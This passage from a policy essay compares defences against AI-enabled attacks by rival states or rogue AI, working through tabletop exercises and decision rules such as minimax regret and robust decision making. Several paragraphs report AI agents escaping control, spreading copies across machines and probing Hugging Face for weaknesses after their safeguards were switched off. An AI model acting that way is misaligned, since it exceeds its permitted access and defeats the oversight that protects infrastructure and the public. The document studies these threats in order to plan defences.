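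- **A race with no attack.** Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs in which China launches a $200 billion AI programme. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who worried most about unsafe AI were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The same disagreement can therefore arise years before officials have an attack to explain.
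- **Criminal attackers in Europe.** Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, tested senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 in each session. The officials knew that criminals were using a particular AI model, but they still spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They also had no baseline survey of which systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first.
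- **An engineered virus.** In ten runs with 119 participants, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning, which would detect an outbreak whether or not anyone had intended it.

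The US Army also held an exercise on AI and cyber defence with 14 industry executives in 2026, but Breaking Defense (2026) describes it as a seminar that produced no definitive answers. None of the 2026 exercises repeats the central test of Robot Insurgency, in which officials must decide whether to suspect a rival state or a rogue AI. However, the European sessions show that officials could not have worked out which systems to defend from the attacker's identity alone.

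### Why faster attribution does not replace resilience

Players in all four runs of RAND's game wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers faster. This would help them decide whether to confront China or ask for its help, and the value of knowing who is attacking can be estimated numerically. In some cases, identifying the attacker would also stop the attack, as it did when Anthropic closed the Chinese hackers' Claude accounts in 2025, but not if a rogue AI already had copies on many machines.

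In Turn 2, the players knew for certain that they faced uncontrolled agents, but they lacked the backups, reliable communications and means of fighting back that they needed to act on that knowledge. This was a harsh test, because the answer came after the agents had had a week to spread. An answer within hours might have let officials isolate the first infected systems, but they would still have needed to know how to do that and how to keep essential services running meanwhile.

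Officials also cannot safely assume that they would identify the attacker within a week. The real cases of 2026 took from days to months, and even an identified break-in may have been preceded by earlier activity. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers traced OpenAI's agents on the site back to May, nearly two months before the break-in that made the news. Working out why an AI acted can take even longer. Anthropic says its agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of Anthropic's own incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and staff.

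An AI's developer may also hold much of the evidence about an attack, as Anthropic did with its test accidents. A government that wants quick answers therefore needs its own forensic experts, and it needs developers to keep such records and report what they find. Officials in the European exercises relied on whatever the developer chose to tell them. Washington would have even less access to evidence held by a Chinese developer, which is another reason for the private channel that RAND's players wanted.

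Even a correct technical account of an attack may not settle who is responsible for it. After the Hugging Face break-in, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to describing the AI as acting on its own, because people at OpenAI had decided to switch off specific safeguards. *Unprecedented* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes this criticism alongside OpenAI's account. Such a dispute would be more dangerous between states. A government whose AI agents had been caught attacking a rival could say that they had escaped, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe it.

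Resilience gives officials more time to decide how to respond. In the CSIS games, players felt they had to stall while investigators looked for the attacker, but also had to be seen to act. Waiting was harder to defend when hospitals had little power and people were freezing at home. If backup systems keep the heating and hospitals running, leaders can wait longer before retaliating, which gives investigators more time to find out whether the suspect did it.

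## When is resilience the choice of least regret?

RAND's players had no budget limit, but a finance ministry has to choose between measures, usually without odds that its experts would agree on. It can do so by estimating how much the government would regret each policy in each future it might face. Resilience does well on that test under some assumptions and badly under others, and simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter.

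### Three meanings of "no regrets"

RAND's players called a response "no-regret" if it would be right no matter who had attacked. Closing a security hole was one example. This definition doesn't cover the case where nobody attacks, which the players had no reason to consider because their scenario began with an attack.

In policy papers the phrase can mean instead that a measure costs little if the danger never arrives. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published 23 "low-regret" recommendations in August 2026 to prepare the United States for AI systems that do more and more of the research on AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose that any such policy should meet five criteria:

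1. It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
3. It has low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
4. It does not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
5. It does not create a new regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

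The third criterion addresses regret, while the others mostly guard against side effects. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue for measures that reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

Resilience is one of seven areas in which Fist and colleagues find measures that meet all five criteria. Their resilience proposals cover cybersecurity and biosecurity. But their list of 23 policies also includes tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which are aimed at rival states and would do little about an AI that had escaped from an American company. A policy can therefore be low-regret in this sense without protecting against both kinds of threat. The criteria also don't rank the policies that meet them, so they wouldn't help a government that could afford only five of the 23 decide which to choose.

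In decision theory, a no-regret policy in the strict sense is best in every future. Such policies are uncommon because the best action usually differs from one future to another. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, quote a 1967 textbook that calls situations with a single best rule "rare and uninteresting". The case for resilience needs only the weaker claim that it is never much worse than the best policy, which requires a way to measure how much worse it is.

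### Dominance, worst loss and regret

Let L(x, s) be the loss a government suffers if it picks policy x and future s occurs. The loss includes the damage from any attack and the cost of the policy.

One policy dominates another if it loses no more in any future and loses less in at least one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the advice to avoid dominated choices as close to universally accepted. This advice seldom decides between serious proposals, because most of them do best in some future.

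The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule for choosing among the remaining policies when nobody can give the odds. Under Wald's rule, minimax loss, the planner finds the worst loss for each policy and picks the policy whose worst loss is smallest. Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, called this "ultrapessimistic" and proposed comparing each loss with the smallest loss possible in the same future. The difference is the regret:

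R(x, s) = L(x, s) − min over z of L(z, s)

Here z stands for each policy on the list in turn, so the last term is the smallest loss available in future s. Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the planner finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

Wald's rule and Savage's rule can favour different policies. *Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one policy yields about 6 to 69 units of benefit, depending on a quantity that nobody knows exactly, and the other yields about 16 to 24. Wald's rule favours the steadier policy because its worst result is about 16 rather than 6. Savage's rule favours the riskier policy because a planner who wrongly picks it gives up at most about 18 units, while one who wrongly picks the steadier policy can give up about 52.

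### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and they are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose an attack by either adversary does 100 points of damage to an unprepared country, and attacks by both do 180. Each of three policies costs 10 points, whether or not an attack comes. Deterrence prevents 70 points of damage from a rival state and none from a rogue AI, and AI control does the reverse. Resilience prevents 45 points of damage from either. If both attack, resilience prevents 90 points and each specialised policy prevents 60. The table gives the losses, with regrets in brackets.

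| Policy (illustrative figures) | State attack | Rogue AI attack | Both | Neither | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 40 (0) | 110 (70) | 130 (30) | 10 (10) | 70 |
| AI control | 110 (70) | 40 (0) | 130 (30) | 10 (10) | 70 |
| Resilience | 65 (25) | 65 (25) | 100 (0) | 10 (10) | 25 |
| Do nothing | 100 (60) | 100 (60) | 180 (80) | 0 (0) | 80 |

No policy dominates another, because each is best in one of the four futures. Resilience has the lowest maximum regret, 25 points, although it is not the best policy against either threat alone. It is also the best choice under Wald's rule of minimizing the worst possible loss, since its worst loss is 100 points and every other policy's is at least 130.

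Resilience meets two of the three meanings of "no-regret". It scores 35 points better than doing nothing, whichever adversary attacks, and only 10 points worse if neither does. Neither resilience nor any other policy in the table meets the strict meaning, which requires zero regret in every column.

If half the money buys half the effect, resilience dominates an equal split of the money between deterrence and AI control. The split loses 75 points if either threat arises alone, 130 if both arise and 10 if neither does. Resilience does better in three of these four futures and equally well in the fourth.

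That result depends on how well resilience works. The split has a largest regret of 35 points. Resilience has the same largest regret if it loses 75 points under each single threat. In that case it prevents 35 points of damage, half of what the right specialised policy prevents. If it prevents less than half, the split has the smaller largest regret. With these costs and linear effects, a supporter of resilience therefore has to show that it is at least half as effective against each threat as the policy designed for that threat, not only that it helps against both.

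Losses may not fall in proportion to spending. If the first half of the money for deterrence or AI control prevented 50 of the 70 points, the split would lose only 60 points under either single threat, fewer than resilience would. But a half-funded deterrent may prevent almost no loss if the adversary doesn't believe the threat.

### What the odds would add

A government that could estimate how likely each future is would normally compare policies by their expected losses. A policy's expected loss is the sum of its losses in each future, each multiplied by the chance of that future.

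Suppose exactly one attack will come, and let p be the chance that it comes from the state. The expected loss is 110 − 70p points for deterrence, 40 + 70p for AI control and 65 for resilience. Resilience is best only when p is between about 36% and 64%. Deterrence is best above that range, and AI control is best below it. If the expected loss for resilience were 70 points instead of 65, the range would shrink to between about 43% and 57%, and at 75 points it would disappear.

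The range of odds that favors a compromise can be far narrower than this, and the compromise can still be the minimax regret choice. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a delivery robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one, which the client will accept, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on gains 10,000 units if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Going back gains nothing. Stopping to check gains 5,001 in the first case and loses 4,999 in the second. Checking is the minimax regret choice, with a largest regret of 4,999 against 10,000 for the alternatives. Yet it has the best expected payoff only if the chance that one cupcake is broken is between 49.99% and 50.01%. A planner who recommends a compromise because it minimizes maximum regret should therefore also work out the range of odds that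 would justify it.

By the same arithmetic, knowing the threat in advance is worth 25 points, because the government would choose the right specialised policy and lose 40 points instead of 65. That is two and a half times the price of any policy in the table. Knowing is worth less when the government is already fairly sure. If the chance of a state attack is 90%, it will choose deterrence anyway, at an expected loss of 47 points, and certainty saves only 7. Both values assume that the government learns the answer before it spends the money. Identifying the attacker on the night of an attack comes too late to guide that spending, though it can still prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

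An attack may never come. Suppose that the two threats are equally likely and never coincide, and that q is the chance of an attack over the period that the investment covers. The expected loss is then 10 + 55q with resilience and 100q without it, so resilience has the lower expected loss only if q exceeds about 22%. Minimax regret ignores how likely an attack is, so it favours resilience even when q is 1% and the expected loss is about 10.6 points with resilience and 1 point without it.

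The threshold is lower if resilience also has benefits in peacetime. Backups, for example, help after floods, failed software updates and ordinary crime. If these benefits were worth 6 of the 10 points, resilience would beat doing nothing once the chance of attack exceeded about 9%. If they covered the whole cost, resilience would dominate doing nothing, and the government could prefer it without estimating the chance of attack. This gives Fist and colleagues' third criterion a precise meaning. Resilience may still be worse than the other uses of the money, and real opportunity costs may be much higher than 10 points.

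### Adding a future can reverse the choice

A regret calculation covers only the futures on the planner's list. Suppose the planner adds a rogue AI so capable that it breaks through hardened systems and destroys most of the means of recovery. In this future, deterrence loses 1,010 points, resilience and doing nothing lose 1,000 each, and AI control loses only 410. Resilience therefore has a regret of 590, while the largest regret for AI control across all five futures is still 70, from the ordinary state attack. AI control becomes the choice of least regret, although the other four futures are unchanged.

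A less extreme case would also cause the flip, as long as AI control beats resilience by more than 70 points in the added future. Under this rule, the likelihood of that future makes no difference, so a one-in-a-million chance has the same effect as a one-in-two chance.

Expected loss can be used to judge when switching to AI control is reasonable. Suppose again that exactly one attack will happen, and that the ordinary state and rogue attacks are equally likely. AI control then has the lower expected loss if the chance of the overwhelming AI is above one in 60, or about 1.7%. A government that puts the chance at 5% has good reason to put AI control first, but if it puts the chance at one in 10,000, it would be basing its whole budget on a remote possibility.

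The list also has to treat both threats alike, because including the extreme version of only one largely determines which policy has the least regret. If the planner adds an equally overwhelming state attack, which only deterrence can reduce, the policy of least regret is the even split between deterrence and AI control. Its largest regret is 300 points, compared with 590 for resilience.

Minimax regret handles one kind of disaster better than Wald's rule. Suppose instead that an AI does 1,000 points of damage whatever the government has bought. The three policies each lose 1,010 points and doing nothing loses 1,000. Wald's rule now favours doing nothing, because it saves 10 points in a future where no policy reduces the damage. Regrets in that future are 10 at most, so minimax regret still favours resilience. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*,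 give this kind of case as a reason to look at regret rather than cost. They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was slightly lower under minimax regret, at 0.329, than under Wald's rule, at 0.343.

Their main example shows that a real plan can depend on only a few scenarios. Britain's electricity system operator uses minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for a future winter. Too little capacity risks blackouts, and too much wastes money. The 2015 analysis used a cost of £17,000 for each megawatt-hour of electricity that customers needed and did not get, and £49,000 for each megawatt of new capacity. For the winter of 2019–20, the planners considered 19 scenarios, made up of five core scenarios about how supply and demand might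 develop and 14 variations, such as a severe winter.

Anderson and Zachary found that two of the 19 scenarios determined the recommended 47.8 gigawatts. Both were variations rather than core scenarios, and they were the most extreme at either end. The planners could have altered the other 17 without changing the recommendation, so long as none became more extreme than those two. Mathematically, at most two scenarios determine the minimax regret choice when a planner sets a single quantity, such as total capacity, and the regrets have a suitably regular shape. Each additional quantity raises the limit by one.

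The operator examined its variations more thoroughly in 2017, and that year's recommendation held up. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule largely replaces arguments about probabilities with arguments about which extreme scenarios to include. Someone planning for AI threats would find those arguments harder, since electricity planners at least have records of past winters.

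The limit on how many scenarios can determine the decision does not apply when a government accepts or rejects whole projects, as it might with a list of resilience measures. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which removing any one scenario changes the decision, so a planner cannot assume that checking the two most extreme futures is enough.

### Adding a policy can change the choice too

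Which policy has the least regret also depends on which policies are being compared, and adding one can change the answer even if the new policy isn't chosen. Suppose a government is choosing between resilience and a hybrid that moves some money into deterrence, and it considers only a threat from a rival state alone or a rogue AI alone. Someone then proposes a preventive strike on the rival's AI programme, which would work well against the state but make matters worse if the danger was a rogue AI.

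| Policy | Loss, state attack | Loss, rogue AI attack | Largest regret without the strike | Largest regret with the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 65 | 65 | 15 | 45 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 85 | 20 | 30 |
| Preventive strike | 20 | 120 | Not listed | 55 |

If a strike is not an option, resilience has a lower maximum regret than the hybrid. Adding the strike as an option lowers the best possible loss under a state attack from 50 points to 20, which adds 30 to the regret of both other policies in that future. Resilience then has a maximum regret of 45 and the hybrid 30, so the government switches to the hybrid, even though it rejects the strike.

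Theorists say that such a rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. The objection matters in government because the people who propose options often have a stake in the result. In this example, the rule picks the hybrid if the strike's promised loss under a state attack is below 45 points and resilience if it is above 45. A ministry that wanted more deterrence could get it by giving an optimistic estimate of the loss for a strike it never expected anyone to order.

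Anderson and Zachary prove that such manipulation can work for any policy that is the single best choice in at least one future. Somebody can make that policy the minimax regret choice by adding an option with suitably designed costs. All four policies in the earlier table meet this condition, including doing nothing. In another of their examples, the rule selects only project Y from a list of X, Y and Z, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. In procurement, a firm could therefore affect a rival's chances by submitting a bid that was bound to lose.

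They suggest measuring regret from the median result in each future rather than the best, because an extreme option has less effect on the median. This would make some manipulation harder, but it would not help with the preventive strike. When the strike is on the list, the hybrid has the median loss in both futures and is still the choice of least regret.

Anderson and Zachary show that, with three or more options, any continuous regret-based rule that satisfies the independence principle is equivalent to minimising expected loss under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to use regret without assigning probabilities therefore has to accept that the choice will depend on which options are listed.

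### The case for the rule

Defenders of minimax regret accept that it violates the principle but question whether this does any harm. Manski points out that Chernoff's only argument was a feeling that a reasonable rule would not behave this way. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that such principles are not by themselves a sound basis for judging a rule, because the context of the decision matters. Manski's own test is whether the violation leads anyone to a dominated choice. When minimax regret gives a single answer, that answer is never dominated. The preventive strike example passes this test because the hybrid is better than resilience against a state and worse against a rogue AI, so neither dominates the other. Switching between them may be a mistake, but not one the government could have recognised in advance. This answers the charge of irrationality but is a weaker answer to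 the worry about manipulation, because a ministry can still steer a government from one undominated policy to another.

Other defenders start from axioms, the conditions that a choice rule should satisfy. Milnor began this work at RAND with *Games Against Nature* (1951). Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) unified much of it, and Anderson and Zachary summarise the result as eight axioms that together imply minimax regret. One of the eight says that if some existing option is at least as good as a new one in every future, adding the new one cannot change the choice among the existing options. Adding a preventive strike with losses of 55 and 120 would therefore not change the choice, because the hybrid already does better against both threats.

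*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that a condition of this kind rules out the decoy effect, in which a shop steers customers towards a product by placing a plainly worse one beside it. The version of the strike with a loss of 20 is not a decoy in this sense. If it would work that well, resilience is further from the best available response to a state attack than the government had thought, and it seems reasonable to take that into account. This defence fails if the strike is not really available, so a government that would never order one, for legal or moral reasons, should leave it off the list.

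Stoye also interprets the violations differently, as a sign that the decision-maker perceives ambiguity, meaning that no single set of odds describes what the decision-maker believes. The violations would then result from deep uncertainty rather than a defect in the rule. Theorists still work on this basis. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats the failure of independence as well known and builds on Stoye's version of the rule, which has a weaker condition on new options.

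Manski favors minimax regret because maximum regret measures how far a decision can fall short of the best one when the decision-maker does not know the true situation. A policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every future on the list, which is what supporters of resilience want to claim for it. Manski also finds that minimax regret makes sensible use of evidence. In a typical medical trial with equal groups, it leads to roughly the same choice as picking the treatment with the better average result, while under Wald's rule the trial data have no effect on the choice. This matters for AI policy because the evidence about state and rogue attacks is changing quickly, and a government needs a rule that lets it change its mind.

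Minimising the largest regret can lead to a very different policy from maximising average welfare. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to climate policy using 100 models of the economy and the climate. The chosen policy reached net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. When they gave every model the same probability and maximised expected welfare, the date was nearly 30 years later. The difference came largely from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth, because cutting emissions too slowly causes very large regrets in those models. For deviations of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon from the ideal total, the largest regret from emitting too much was about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little. An AI planner who applies minimax regret to a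 list that includes a few futures with irreversible damage should expect those futures to dominate the result in the same way.

Halpern and Leung offer a compromise between ignoring the odds and stating them exactly. The planner considers several sets of odds, gives each a weight from 0 to 1 for how seriously to take it, and multiplies each expected regret by its weight before looking for the largest. With equal weights, this is ordinary minimax regret applied to several sets of odds, and with a single set it is the same as minimising expected loss. As evidence comes in, the planner raises the weight of the odds that predicted it better. In the example with the overwhelming rogue AI, the planner could treat each future as a separate hypothesis and give the four ordinary ones a weight of 1. Resilience then becomes the choice again if the overwhelming AI has a weight below about 0.12.

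Someone still has to defend that weight, and the decision to include the overwhelming AI in the list of possible futures. Dominitz and Manski warn against leaving out real possibilities because of confidence that the evidence does not support, and against including so much that the planner ignores credible information. Decision theory does not settle which futures are realistic enough to include, so a planner has reason to test a policy over many futures before trusting an answer based on five.

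## How can a policy be tested when nobody can give the odds?

### Planning without a named enemy

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American defence planners lost the enemy they had measured their forces against. They still had to buy ships and aircraft that would serve for decades, without knowing who the next enemy would be. During the 1990s, researchers at RAND developed capabilities-based planning, which the Pentagon introduced in 2001. Under this approach, planners start from what the forces should be able to do and judge a purchase by how many different situations it would help with. In a 2012 review of RAND's work on planning under uncertainty, Paul Davis describes the aim as "capabilities suitable for a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances", within a budget.

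One of Davis's examples compares enemy strength with the warning time before a war. The forces the United States expected to have in the mid-to-late 1990s would probably have failed in wars that began with little warning. A fairly small force that could arrive quickly with precision weapons would have given the country a chance in many more of those wars, at least if it had effective allies. Planners who looked only at their standard scenario would have missed most of that benefit.

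The approach also had drawbacks. In the early years some officials refused to discuss particular adversaries at all, and planners often put off choosing what to buy within the budget. A government preparing for AI attacks could make both mistakes. If its planners never mention China or a rogue AI, they can overlook that only China has missiles. They could also keep adding capabilities that would help against any adversary without deciding which ones to fund.

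To avoid vagueness, Davis proposes a small set of test scenarios, chosen so that a force able to handle all of them could probably handle whatever happens. For a study of fast conventional strikes, RAND used three types of case to test how quickly the United States could respond, whether it could find moving targets and whether it could destroy buried ones.

Civil emergency managers use a similar approach called all-hazards planning. They plan once for the jobs that most disasters create, such as warning the public, moving people to safety and keeping hospitals open, and then add annexes for particular hazards. A town gets one chain of command and one set of radios, and its staff practise with them in ordinary floods. But this approach can make planners overlook how hazards differ. Crowded shelters save lives in a flood but spread infection in an epidemic. Reconnecting a hospital's computers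 as soon as they work again makes sense if the intruder has gone, but not if copies of it remain on the network.

### Robust decision making, step by step

Neither tradition tells a planner how to check that a policy copes with many futures. Robust decision making (RDM) checks this by computer simulation. In a conventional analysis, experts agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan given that forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RDM as running this analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails.

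Their main example is a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. RAND helped the agency test it.

1. The people involved frame the decision by listing the uncertainties they cannot control, the policy levers they can, the relationships that link actions to results, and the measures of success. The agency's uncertainties included the future climate and the price of imported water. Recycling and groundwater storage were among its levers. A computer model supplied the relationships, and the measure was the cost of the plan plus the cost of any shortages.
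2. Analysts run each policy through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. RAND used 200.
3. They find the conditions under which the policy fails. The agency counted a future as a failure if costs were at least 20% above its best estimate, which happened in nearly 120 of the 200. Statistical analysis traced the failures to three of the six uncertain factors: a drop in rainfall of 10% or more, a drop of 3% or more in the share of rain reaching the aquifers, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imports. The plan was in trouble only when all three occurred together.
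4. They revise the policy and test it again. Making every improvement under consideration straight away would have removed almost all the failures, but the agency also had to consider how difficult each version would be to carry out.
5. They choose signposts, which are trends to monitor because a certain reading should trigger a change of course. In one version of the plan, the agency kept its original early actions but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if the gap passed a set threshold. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency adopted this version with more recycling and more storage of surplus water, which left 25.

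Analysts may repeat this loop several times, and then they look for cases where their recommendation fails. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate this with a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies by Robalino and Lempert, who generated 1,611 futures and varied only the five most important uncertainties to keep the analysis manageable. Finally, Robalino and Lempert searched the full range of uncertainties for counterexamples.

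The method can also show that a dispute depends on an assumption nobody has examined. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11, and the amount a future Congress would pay to uninsured property owners. Both official bodies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Without needing agreement on the odds of an attack, the analysts found that renewing the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation.

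Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues credit the analysis with a significant part in the debate. This is RAND's assessment of its own work, and it covers the work's influence, not its results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody can yet observe how decisions made with these tools turn out over the long run. Existing evaluations mostly look at how people use and perceive the tools.

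### The munitions study

The most relevant security application of RDM is in choosing weapons stocks. In a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Loeb (2005) criticised US planners for deciding how many precision-guided munitions to buy by predicting demand from a few specific scenarios, without making cost an integral part of the calculation. Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used RDM to choose a mix of air-launched munitions in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*.

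Lempert and colleagues built a quick model that assigned weapons to targets, and placed it inside a program that generated many thousands of possible futures, each a twenty-year series of military campaigns. They ran alternative purchasing strategies through these futures, looked for the conditions in which each did badly, and tested improved versions. They examined one strategy, "Big+Deter-Mixed", in both a moderate and an extreme scenario. They found a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Its robustness depended on the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing those used up in each campaign.

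The result about replacement rules matters for resilience because recovering from an attack also uses up stocks. A government could buy enough spare transformers and generator fuel for one AI attack, recover well, and have no supplies left for another six months later. A test that ends once power is restored would miss this. The munitions study was a proof of concept, so it shows that analysts can apply RDM to a security problem, but not that forces chosen this way fight better.

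The method is harder to apply to AI because it needs a model of how attacks cause damage. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, recommended RDM for US Air Force investment decisions. Their workshop participants worried about whether suitable models existed, how accurate they were, and whether the Air Force had the staff to use them. Leftwich and colleagues therefore suggested starting with one well-chosen decision and a mostly qualitative analysis, which would avoid the need for models that could handle AI and other emerging technologies. They thought a team could finish such a test in 8 to 12 months.

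### Framing the choice between AI threats

A qualitative test of resilience could start from the frame below. Its entries are illustrative, and no simulation lies behind them.

| Part of the frame | Entries for AI-enabled attacks |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Whether the attacker is a state, a rogue AI or both; its capability; how fast the attack spreads; how much warning there is; how long the attack persists and whether it returns after engineers have removed it |
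| Policy levers | Hardening; backups, spare parts and repair crews; separate communications; attribution; deterrence; alignment and control |
| Relationships | How intrusions spread between networks; how long hospitals can run on their own power; how many sites crews can restore in a day; how suspicion of a country affects the decision to retaliate |
| Measures of success | Deaths; days without power; days until hospitals work normally; mistaken retaliation; cost if no attack comes |

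The government would then have to say what counts as failure, perhaps more than a certain number of deaths or more than ten days without power in any large city. It needs several measures of failure because a policy can do well on one and badly on another. For example, disconnecting a region's networks might stop an attack from spreading but leave the region without power for longer.

A search for failures should probably begin with attacks that persist. Suppose an attack disables 100 power and water sites, and crews can restore five a day. If the attack does not return, they finish in 20 days. But if each working site has a 10% daily chance of being disabled again, recovery stalls at about 50 sites, because the attack then disables five a day on average, as many as the crews restore. About half the sites are then down at any time for as long as the attack lasts. Doubling the crews or halving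 the daily chance would raise the number of working sites towards 100, although progress slows as it gets closer.

Persistence and repair capacity therefore have to vary together in the simulation. An analyst who tested them one at a time, with the other at a comfortable level, could conclude that neither was a problem. Other combinations to examine early are:

- an attack that spreads faster than staff can isolate networks, with no warning beforehand;
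- an outage that outlasts the fuel for backup generators, in a season when roads or supplies are already under strain;
- an intruder that hid for months before acting, so that the backups contain it too;
- a cyberattack during a war, when missiles can destroy the equipment that crews are trying to restart;
- an attacker so capable that hardening hardly slows it.

The search would also test whether resilience is cause-agnostic. Suppose the resilience plan fails whenever reinfection exceeds 5% a day, whoever is attacking. The attacker's identity then matters only because it helps predict how persistent the attack will be. But suppose the plan often fails against states even when reinfection is low, because a state can also bomb the power stations. In that case, the plan protects mainly against rogue AI, and the government should stop describing it as protection against both.

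### Good enough in how many futures?

RDM identifies the futures in which each policy fails, but a government still has to choose between policies that fail in different futures. Many of the method's developers favour robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that is good enough across many futures rather than the best one for the most likely future.

Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, apply a related version of the rule to defence budgets. The planner starts with a best estimate of the chance of attack and the likely damage, while admitting that it is unreliable. The planner also sets a minimum acceptable result, Rc. The robustness of a policy x is the largest error in the estimate that it can tolerate:

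robustness(x) = the largest α such that R(x, p) ≥ Rc for every p within α of the estimate

Here p is a possible set of odds and damages, α is the size of the error, and R(x, p) is the expected result of policy x if p is correct. The planner picks the policy with the greatest robustness. Raising the minimum acceptable result reduces the room for error or leaves it unchanged.

The illustrative losses used earlier to compare regrets show how this works. Suppose exactly one attack will come, and the best estimate is an 80% chance that it comes from a state. Deterrence then has an expected loss of 54 points, and resilience has 65. If the government can accept a loss of up to 70, deterrence is good enough only while the true chance of a state attack is at least 57%, so the estimate can be too high by about 23 percentage points. Resilience is good enough whatever the chance, so it is the better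 choice on this test. If the limit is 60, resilience is never good enough, while deterrence still is even if the estimate is nearly nine points too high. Whoever sets the limit can therefore decide the outcome, which is a reason to set it before anyone sees the results.

This version measures error outward from a best estimate, which is a particular weakness for AI threats. If that estimate is little better than a guess, a policy can be robust to every error near it and still fail in the future that occurs. RDM avoids this by searching a wide range of futures from the start.

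Mogensen and Thorstad, both philosophers, raise two challenges to robust satisficing as RDM researchers present it. One is that it may rely on hidden probabilities. To claim that a policy does well in more futures than its rivals, a planner has to count futures, and the count depends on how the planner divides them. If a loss of 50 points or less is good enough, deterrence and AI control each pass in two of the four futures in the earlier example. If an analyst splits the state attack into nine versions with the same losses, one for each industry attacked, deterrence passes in 10 of 12 futures and AI control in two. The split raises the weight of a state attack from a quarter to three quarters, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the threat.

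Supporters of the rule can reply by counting the plausible sets of odds under which a policy has an acceptable expected result, instead of counting futures. A critic may answer that this only moves the problem, because somebody evenly divided between a 20% and a 60% chance of attack is in effect assuming 40%. That follows if one of the two figures is correct and the planner doesn't know which. On another view, the evidence is too vague for any exact figure to be correct, so counting the sets of odds does not assign a chance to each. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, and note that RDM researchers often call the odds "unknown", which suggests that correct odds exist. The reply also doesn't defend the more common practice of counting futures, since exactly one future will happen.

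Analysts can check whether the result depends on how the futures were divided by repeating the count with different weights on state and rogue attacks. If resilience comes out ahead under most reasonable weights, the division is unlikely to be the reason.

Another challenge is to explain why a planner should look for a policy that is good enough in the most futures, rather than one that is best in the most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad defend the first rule, called robust satisficing, by comparing it to voting, with each set of odds as a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if the ballot lists two similar mixtures, the 60% may split evenly between them and the tax wins with 40%. Robust satisficing avoids this because it works like a vote in which voters approve every option they find acceptable.

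The defence holds only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. RDM studies usually define it as low regret, so adding an option can still change which policy wins, as the preventive strike did in the earlier example. A fixed limit avoids this. Mogensen and Thorstad also prefer a fixed limit because an outcome can be catastrophic even if no available policy would have prevented it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret in 2003, arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Lempert also objects that RDM is meant to help people frame decisions, and that its users compare several rules. Both points are fair, and a government can report regret alongside a fixed limit on deaths. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that some other voting method might do better than approval voting.

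### A plan that changes with the evidence

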